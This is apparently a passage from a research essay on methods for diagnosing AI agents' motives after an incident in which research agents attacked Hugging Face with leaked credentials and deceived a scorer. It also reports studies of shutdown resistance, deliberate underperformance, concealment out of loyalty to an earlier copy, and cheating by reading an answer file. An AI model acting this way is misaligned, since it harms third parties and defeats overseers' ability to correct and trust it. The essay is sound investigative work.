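For expected damage, labellers could copy out the relevant passage and record how likely the agent thought the harm was. A fixed rule could then separate knowledge from recklessness, so readers would not have to make this distinction themselves, which Shen and colleagues' participants found difficult. If the agent gave no estimate, labellers should leave the likelihood blank.

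Labellers should also judge the agent's state of mind before they learn how much harm it caused. No standard correction would work afterwards, because knowing about the harm can shift judgments in different directions. A bad effect made Knobe's chairman seem to have acted more intentionally, while actual harm made the robot seem less blameworthy. The simplest precaution is to end the transcript just before the act in question.

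Hugging Face's name is harder to handle. Many labellers would recognise it and remember what happened, but deleting it would remove evidence that the agent knew it was dealing with a real company. Replacing it with another real company's name would keep most of that evidence.

Using a model as the labeller does not remove the bias. METR's model reviewers tended to adopt the agents' point of view, and other models, like people, attribute more intent to bad side effects than to good ones. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) gave three families of open models 80 stories with good or bad side effects and asked for intent ratings from 0 to 10. The versions fine-tuned to follow instructions rated the bad effects as more intentional, while the original versions showed little difference. Replacing the activity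 in one critical layer of a fine-tuned model with activity from the original version removed the bias.

Those models were much smaller and older than METR's choice, GPT-5.6 Sol, which may not have the same bias. An investigator could check by giving GPT-5.6 Sol two versions of a transcript that differ only in whether the foreseen side effect is good or bad, and comparing its answers about what the agent was trying to do.

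## Tests that could separate the explanations

Careful labelling cannot separate two explanations that predict the same transcript. An agent that attacks a company out of habit and one that attacks because it needs the company's data may type identical commands. To tell them apart, an investigator can change one thing about the situation, run the agent again and see whether it behaves differently. Five explanations of a break-in predict the following:

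| What changes | Trained habit | Mistake | Indifference | Deliberate means | Wish to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets a lawful route to a pass | Often breaks in anyway | May use either, thinking both are allowed | Takes the easier route | Takes the lawful route if it works as well | Breaks in anyway |
| Breaking in stops helping | Carries on | Stops | Stops | Stops | Carries on |
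| The harm grows | No change | No change while the mistake lasts | No change | No prediction | Attacks more eagerly |
| Someone describes the victim | No change | Stops if this corrects the mistake | No change | No prediction | Carries on |
| The instructions state the scope plainly | Little change | Stops if the mistake was about scope | Stops only if it cares about the instruction or the penalty | The same as indifference | Carries on |
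| The agent learns that the target is real | Little change | Stops | No change | No prediction | Carries on, perhaps more eagerly |

"Deliberate means" makes no prediction in three rows because it explains only why the agent broke in. How the agent reacts to harm depends on how much it cares about the victim, so an agent can use a break-in as a means and be indifferent to the damage.

No single change separates all five explanations. The second row, which resembles the guaranteed-outcome test, separates a habit or a wish to harm from the other three. Telling the agent that the target is real separates a mistake from the other four. To distinguish a habit from a wish to harm, the investigator has to change how much harm the attack does.

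### Comparing an agent with the best and worst it could do

Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, turn this kind of reasoning into a measurement. They describe the agent's world as a list of situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of everything that might follow. For any outcome, such as a collision, software calculates how likely it is under the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions), under the policy that makes it most likely and under the one that makes it least likely. Two numbers follow:

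scope of agency = P(best) − P(worst)

intention quotient = (P(agent) − P(worst)) ÷ (P(best) − P(worst))

Here "best" means best at bringing about the outcome, however bad it is. A quotient of 1 means the agent does as much as it could to bring the outcome about, and 0 means it does as much as it could to avoid it. If the scope of agency is close to zero, the agent's choices hardly affect the outcome, and the quotient is weak evidence. The method therefore averages the quotients over a whole run, giving more weight to moments when the agent had more influence.

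The next table applies this to a break-in, with invented probabilities that the agent will get into a company's servers.

| Moment | Worst policy | Agent's policy | Best policy | Scope of agency | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before it has credentials | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| After another agent posts credentials | 0 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| After it starts an attack script | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

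In the last row, even the worst policy has a 5 per cent chance because the script may succeed whatever the agent does next. The weighted quotient is:

(0.10 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 + 0.80 + 0.90) ≈ 0.86

A plain average would be 0.67 because it gives the first moment, when the agent could do little, as much weight as the others.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian on a slippery road where a parked truck blocks the view. They required a quotient of at least 0.75 and an average scope of agency of at least 0.5 before calling the behaviour intentional. The car fell short on both, with a quotient of 0.73 and a scope of agency of only 0.18, since no policy could have changed much in those conditions. So they generated similar scenarios, varying how slippery the road was, whether the truck was there and how cautious the pedestrian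 was. With 21 scenarios in total, the quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope of agency to 0.50, enough to call the behaviour intentional. A second car's quotient settled at about 0.53, and its case was still undecided after 100 scenarios. A third car's quotient was 0.14, which counted as evidence that it did not intend to hit anyone.

The verdict on the first car was correct. According to *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba's later thesis, he and his colleagues had programmed it to drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. The thesis calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices" and suggests setting them to match the standard of proof, so that a criminal case would need a higher quotient than a civil one. It adds that an agent that intends an outcome may score below 1 if its training ended early, if it is balancing several goals, or if it learned in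 a world slightly different from the one it acts in.

The method has trouble distinguishing side effects from intended harm. In the invented example from earlier sections, a break-in leaves the company with a repair bill 60 per cent of the time. If the noisiest possible intruder would cause a bill 95 per cent of the time, the agent's quotient for the bill is 0.60 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.63, which is undecided. If the company detected every break-in, the quotient would be 1, even for an agent that had never thought about repairs. The investigator would need a scenario in which the agent could reach its goal without causing the harm, such as one with equally useful quiet and noisy ways in. An agent that wants to cause damage would choose the noisy way, one that cares about the company would choose the quiet way if it had to break in, and an indifferent agent would have no preference.

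Applying the method to the July agents would be much harder. It needs an accurate model of the agent's surroundings, and nobody has one for the internet. It also examines only one agent at a time. Finally, it doesn't represent what the agent believed, so an agent that was wrong about the scorer could get a low quotient for passing even if passing was its only goal. Cano Córdoba and colleagues say that, partly for this reason, they can claim only "incomplete evidence" of intentional behaviour.

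### A shutdown experiment

With language models, researchers usually change the instructions instead of doing the calculation. Google DeepMind's 2025 study *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* took this approach. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that some models sabotaged the mechanism for shutting them down, which looked like self-preservation. DeepMind re-created the situation with its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. The model had to request a series of maths problems and submit all the answers at the end. The third problem came with a notice that requesting the next one would shut the model down before it could submit any answers.

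Over 1,000 runs of each version, the model made that next request immediately:

- in 7 per cent of runs when its instructions did not mention a shutdown;
- in 84 per cent when they warned it that it might receive a shutdown notice and must comply;
- in 100 per cent when they made clear that this took precedence over everything else.

The model still complied in 100 per cent of runs when the researchers told it that it would be wiped and replaced. It also always complied when they returned to the original instructions but moved the shutdown to after it had submitted its answers. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied in every run when given the clearest instructions.

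The control with the late shutdown is the most informative. It kept the shutdown but removed the conflict with the task, so a strong general dislike of being switched off should still have shown up. The effect of the clearer instructions is harder to interpret, because they also included an order to keep making requests. The researchers had noticed that the model sometimes treated doing nothing as the way to comply. Their strict measure also counted a model as resisting if it looked around before complying. Some of the apparent resistance was therefore confusion about how to obey.

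In a follow-up, Palisade found that clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. DeepMind's team tried Palisade's wording and found it less effective than their own. They accept that both sets of results do not rule out a mild preference for survival.

One reader objected that "ambiguity" was the wrong diagnosis. He argued that the model understood that avoiding shutdown would help it finish, and complied only because it cared even more about explicit instructions. One of the researchers replied that reasoning about the task at hand was enough to explain the results, without any general drive to survive. Both think the model resisted in order to finish its maths problems, which makes resistance a means in the table's terms, but they disagree about how worrying that is.

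A perfect score also would not rule out rare resistance. If a model's true rate of resistance were 0.3 per cent, 1,000 runs would show no resistance about 5 per cent of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). OpenAI launched at least 10,000 agents in July, and a 0.3 per cent rate would mean about 30 of every 10,000 resisted.

The July agents were told clearly which flaw to use and warned that any other approach would fail. This warning presented the limit as a scoring rule, which gives an agent a reason to hide another approach from the scorer, and did not make clear that staying within the limit matters more than passing. Researchers could rerun the exercise and tell the agents this explicitly, adding that reporting an impossible exercise is an acceptable result. If the attacks stopped, unclear priorities would be part of the explanation. But an indifferent agent that obeys clear orders would also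 stop, so the rerun would not show that the agents cared about anyone outside the exercise.

### The hundredfold drop

OpenAI made a broader change in the test described earlier, in which attacks on outside infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It replaced the short, generic instructions it uses for research models with the standing instructions and surrounding software its customers get.

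OpenAI's technical report does not name the model or give the two rates, and "can drop" may describe the best of several results. One passage attributes the result to ChatGPT's set-up. Another attributes it to the set-up of Codex, the company's coding product, and calls the experiments preliminary.

A drop that large is hard to explain by a habit that operates regardless of context, or by a strong wish to harm. It fits the other three explanations about equally well. The customer instructions for Codex encourage the model both to stay within bounds and to prevent harmful actions. They might correct a mistake about what is allowed, remind an inattentive agent to consider other people, or give an indifferent agent an order that it follows without caring why. The surrounding software changed at the same time, and could have reduced attacks by limiting what the model could reach or how long it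 could work. A model that sees a customer's set-up may also conclude that it is no longer in an exercise.

OpenAI could separate some of these explanations by testing the new instructions with the old software, and the old instructions with the new software. It could then test two versions of the new instructions, one that mentions only the scope of the task and another that mentions only harm to outsiders. If most of the improvement came from the sentence about outsiders, the agents had probably been inattentive, and gave the harm some weight once reminded of it. If most of it came from the sentence about scope, they were probably obedient but no more concerned about outsiders than before.

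Even a drop this large would leave a safety risk. A hundredth of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face is about seven, and it took only one to find the exposed credentials and share them.

### Changing one thing without changing others

Even a small edit to the instructions can have several effects. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya studied models that deliberately did badly on an arithmetic test. A document told the models that those scoring above 50 per cent would not be deployed and would have knowledge removed. DeepSeek R1 kept its score at or below 50 per cent in 60.5 per cent of runs, which looked like self-protection. Its reasoning suggested that it thought the developers wanted a low score, because they had said they hoped to find out whether it could be deployed. When Gerson and Aditya clarified this, the rate fell to 4.2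 per cent. For OpenAI's o3, it fell from 31.6 per cent to zero.

The conclusion that confusion fully explains the low scores seems slightly too strong. The edit removed the misleading sentence, but it also made the document longer and moved the part about consequences into a change log, with a note that models were not meant to see it. The models may have cared about the consequences but paid less attention to them in the change log.

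Gerson and Aditya recommend giving a model clear instructions, a realistic setting and no hints that it should misbehave. A hint is especially troublesome if it includes both a bad action and a reason for it, because the model may just be following the suggestion. Agents filled the July message board with such hints, posting methods of attack together with arguments for using them. Running the same exercise with and without the board would show how many agents attack without encouragement.

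A test may also miss a real motive. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson asked the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors. Company files revealed that the company's main client was using its product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. The model disclosed this in 65 per cent of runs. Changing the client's country to Sweden lowered the rate only to 59 per cent, so the country seemed not to matter. But after they removed several of the model's other reasons to disclose, the same change cut the rate from 19 per cent to 3 per cent.

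Like Louis in the earlier bomb example, who had more than one sufficient reason to act, the July agents tended to have several apparent reasons for joining the attack. If an investigator removed one, such as the hope of finding the scorer's code, and the attack continued, it might still have been one of the agents' original reasons. The investigator would need to remove reasons together as well as one at a time.

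The same study found that the source of a message can matter more than its content. R1 found a note saying that someone had made a test too easy, to stop the military from using AI models in weapons. It concealed this in 46.9 per cent of runs when the note came from an earlier copy of itself, but in only 7.4 per cent when the note came from a human whistleblower. R1 often reasoned that it should be consistent with a model that shared its values. Nearly all the July agents ran on one model, so a useful test would be to rerun them with the same messages attributed to strangers. If far fewer joined, loyalty to their own kind would be a better explanation than the usefulness of what the other agents had found.

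### Reruns that could settle the July case

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a proposal METR posted that July, shortly before its investigators went to OpenAI. METR said outside researchers should be able to run the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and find out whether the agents would have done something worse. They should also search the training data for similar incidents. The most thorough investigations would retrain a model without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

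METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, how training produced the behaviour, or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

Retraining is the most direct way to test whether the behavior is a trained habit. OpenAI reports that the research model trained while agents had access to an unintended message board and to the internet. Comparing it with a second model, trained the same way but without those episodes, would show how much they contributed to the behavior. This test would be expensive, and it would not show whether the original agents had intentions, because training can produce both habits and goals.

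Testing whether the agent would behave worse if doing so helped it could help explain why it declined to delete Hugging Face's machines. Its restraint is weak evidence of concern, because nothing suggests that deletion would have helped it. Investigators could build a sealed replica, start the agent from the moment it obtained the key, and arrange for deletion to bring it closer to passing. If the agent still refused, it would be giving up that progress to protect the machines' owner or to follow a rule. Varying who depended on the machines, from no one in an empty test account to patients in a hospital, would help separate these motives, because a rule against deletion would apply equally in every case.

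A model that suspects a replica is a test may behave well for that reason, which would confound the result. Rare behaviour also takes many runs to find. An agent that deletes machines in 1 per cent of runs has about a 74 per cent chance of never doing so in 30 runs (0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74).

Only OpenAI can rerun the research model or give others access to it. GPT-5.6 Sol is easier to test, and METR's figures already allow a rough comparison of the two. Most of METR's transcripts came from OpenAI's search for agents that had used the main message board, which found 1,074 runs of the research model and 122 of Sol. About 95 per cent of the 700 or so attackers ran on the research model, so roughly 62 per cent of its agents on the board joined the attack, compared with about 29 per cent of Sol's. Both groups of agents read the same board and had the same kind of exercise, which suggests that the models'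 training made a difference. But the comparison was not controlled, and Sol's agents may have started at different times or stopped sooner. The percentages also come from rounded totals.

### How far to trust written reasoning

Without reruns, investigators depend mainly on what the agents wrote. Aditya and Gerson first read a model's reasoning to see how it understands its situation. But they use the reasoning to suggest explanations, which they then test by changing the prompt.

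A model's stated reasons for its actions should be treated with caution. When Kimi K2.5 disclosed the surveillance and had to justify its edits, it mentioned protecting investors in every case, legal compliance in 97 per cent and ethics in 84 per cent. Yet removing the ethical problem reduced disclosure by 30 percentage points, about three times as much as removing any other single reason. The reason it gave most often was not the one that most affected its behaviour. When the researchers made it rank its motives, it most often put human rights first, which matched the result more closely.

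A model's account can also depend on whether it is judging itself. In another experiment from *Why Did My Model Do That?*, the related model Kimi K2 Thinking cheated at a guessing game by reading the file that held the answer. When asked about this in a continuation of its own run, it called the shortcut legitimate 80 per cent of the time. It never did so when the same record was presented as someone else's. An agent's defence of its own conduct is therefore poor evidence of how it would judge that conduct in general.

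*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes how training can make a model's explanations less reliable if the model learns to write them to earn a reward. In its example, a model has to work out (5 × 3) + 10 and has a maths book containing the solution, which it must not use. It answers 25 and explains that it multiplied and then added. When the solution is missing from the book, the model gets the answer wrong, so it must have copied the answer before. Someone who read only the explanation would reward the model for honest work. The paper proposes looking for evidence of what caused the answer as well as reading the explanation.

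The July agents may have been less exposed to this pressure. METR notes that OpenAI tries to avoid training on models' chains of thought, and suggests this may be why the agents seemed unconcerned about scorers reading theirs. OpenAI found the agents "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the scorer, and an agent tailoring its reasoning to readers would be unlikely to write those plans down.

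Written reasoning can also influence what a model does. When Aditya and Gerson repeatedly replaced R1's sentences about its earlier copy as the model wrote, concealment fell from 46.9 to 33.0 per cent. So those sentences contributed to the concealment, but most of it remained without them.

An agent's transcript is more reliable evidence of what it knew, including what it knew about its permissions, than of why it acted. An agent that writes "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token" must have represented that fact in some form, even if the sentence had no effect on its next command. If it writes that it is attacking to help its peers, the sentence is accurate only if helping them was really a reason, and the model may be wrong about that.

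Most of the July agents wrote nothing about Hugging Face's repair costs, which is some evidence that they never considered them. Omissions like this are becoming harder to interpret because models increasingly reason without writing it down. The same omission would be weaker evidence if the model could work through a long plan that way.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. In principle, it could show whether an agent represented Hugging Face as a company with staff and users, even if the agent never wrote about them. A representation that appeared only after the attack would be weak evidence of what the agent had considered beforehand.

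Current tools for reading a model's internal activity have not yet helped much in identifying its motives. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that finds unexpected behaviour in transcripts, edits the prompt and measures what changes. They then asked AI agents to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. Some agents had only the transcript and others could also use one of three such tools, but none of the tools improved the predictions.

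The tools often detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never showed whether the feature had caused the behaviour. Both were usually visible in the transcript anyway. Karvonen and colleagues point out that they mostly tested simple behaviours, such as coding mistakes, and that a more sophisticated act, such as deceiving a grader, might leave a clearer trace. They still think the tools can be valuable, because no other method provides the same evidence about a model's internal states.

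Their argument also applies to claims about mistakes. If a tool indicates that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as legitimate", this is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it viewed the bypass as illegitimate. Confirming that requires changing either the prompt or something inside the model. For a July agent, researchers could locate whatever represents the lack of permission and strengthen it. If the agent then stopped, it had probably been giving that fact too little attention. If it carried on, the fact had little influence on its choice even when prominent, which is closer to indifference. The change could also disrupt other things in the model, so the researchers would have to check that the agent still worked normally.

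Investigators could also train a model to predict whether edits to a prompt would change its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues did this with two open models, and both improved, even on kinds of prompt that were not in their training. A model that predicted this reliably could help investigators choose which reruns to try first.

### Combining the clues

An investigator can use Bayes' rule to work out how far two ambiguous clues narrow down the explanations. Suppose she starts with probabilities of 0.3 for a mistake, 0.6 for indifference and 0.1 for a wish to harm (all probabilities in this example are invented). She then learns that the agent said an attack was out of scope but continued, and that it declined to delete the victim's machines. For each explanation, she multiplies the starting probability by the chance of seeing each clue if that explanation were true.

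| Explanation | Starting probability | Says "out of scope", continues | Declines to delete | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.009 | 5% |
| Indifference | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 93% |
| Wish to harm | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 3% |

Each final probability is one product divided by the total of the products, 0.194. The percentages add up to 101 because of rounding. The first clue counts mainly against a mistake, and the second counts against a wish to harm. Indifference gains probability because it is the only explanation that fits both clues.

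The result depends heavily on the figure of 0.05, the probability of seeing the first clue if the agent was mistaken. An agent can know that it has left its exercise and still be mistaken about something else, such as whether the target is real or the owner has agreed. If allowing for such mistakes raises the figure to 0.25, the probability of a mistake rises from 5 to 20 per cent and the probability of indifference falls to 78 per cent.

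Multiplying the two likelihoods also assumes that the clues are independent once we know which explanation is true. That could easily be wrong, because a hostile agent careful enough to comment on scope might also avoid conspicuous damage. If such an agent would decline to delete machines 60 per cent of the time, the second clue no longer favours any explanation, and the probability of a wish to harm is 14 per cent instead of 3.

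The same caution applies to combining evidence from several agents. With the original figures, each agent that says "out of scope" and continues lowers the odds of a mistake, relative to indifference, by a factor of ten. Three such agents lower the odds by a factor of a thousand only if they are independent evidence. If they ran on the same model and read the same messages, the second and third may add almost no evidence.

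The example also leaves out trained habit. Suppose the investigator gives habit half of indifference's starting probability and thinks both clues are as likely under one as under the other. Each then ends up at 46 per cent, and more transcripts of the same kind would never separate them. A rerun in which breaking in no longer helps might separate them. The investigator might expect the agent to stop breaking in 90 per cent of the time under indifference or a mistake, 20 per cent under habit and 10 per cent under a wish to harm. If the agent does stop, indifference rises to 75 per cent and habit falls to 17 per cent.
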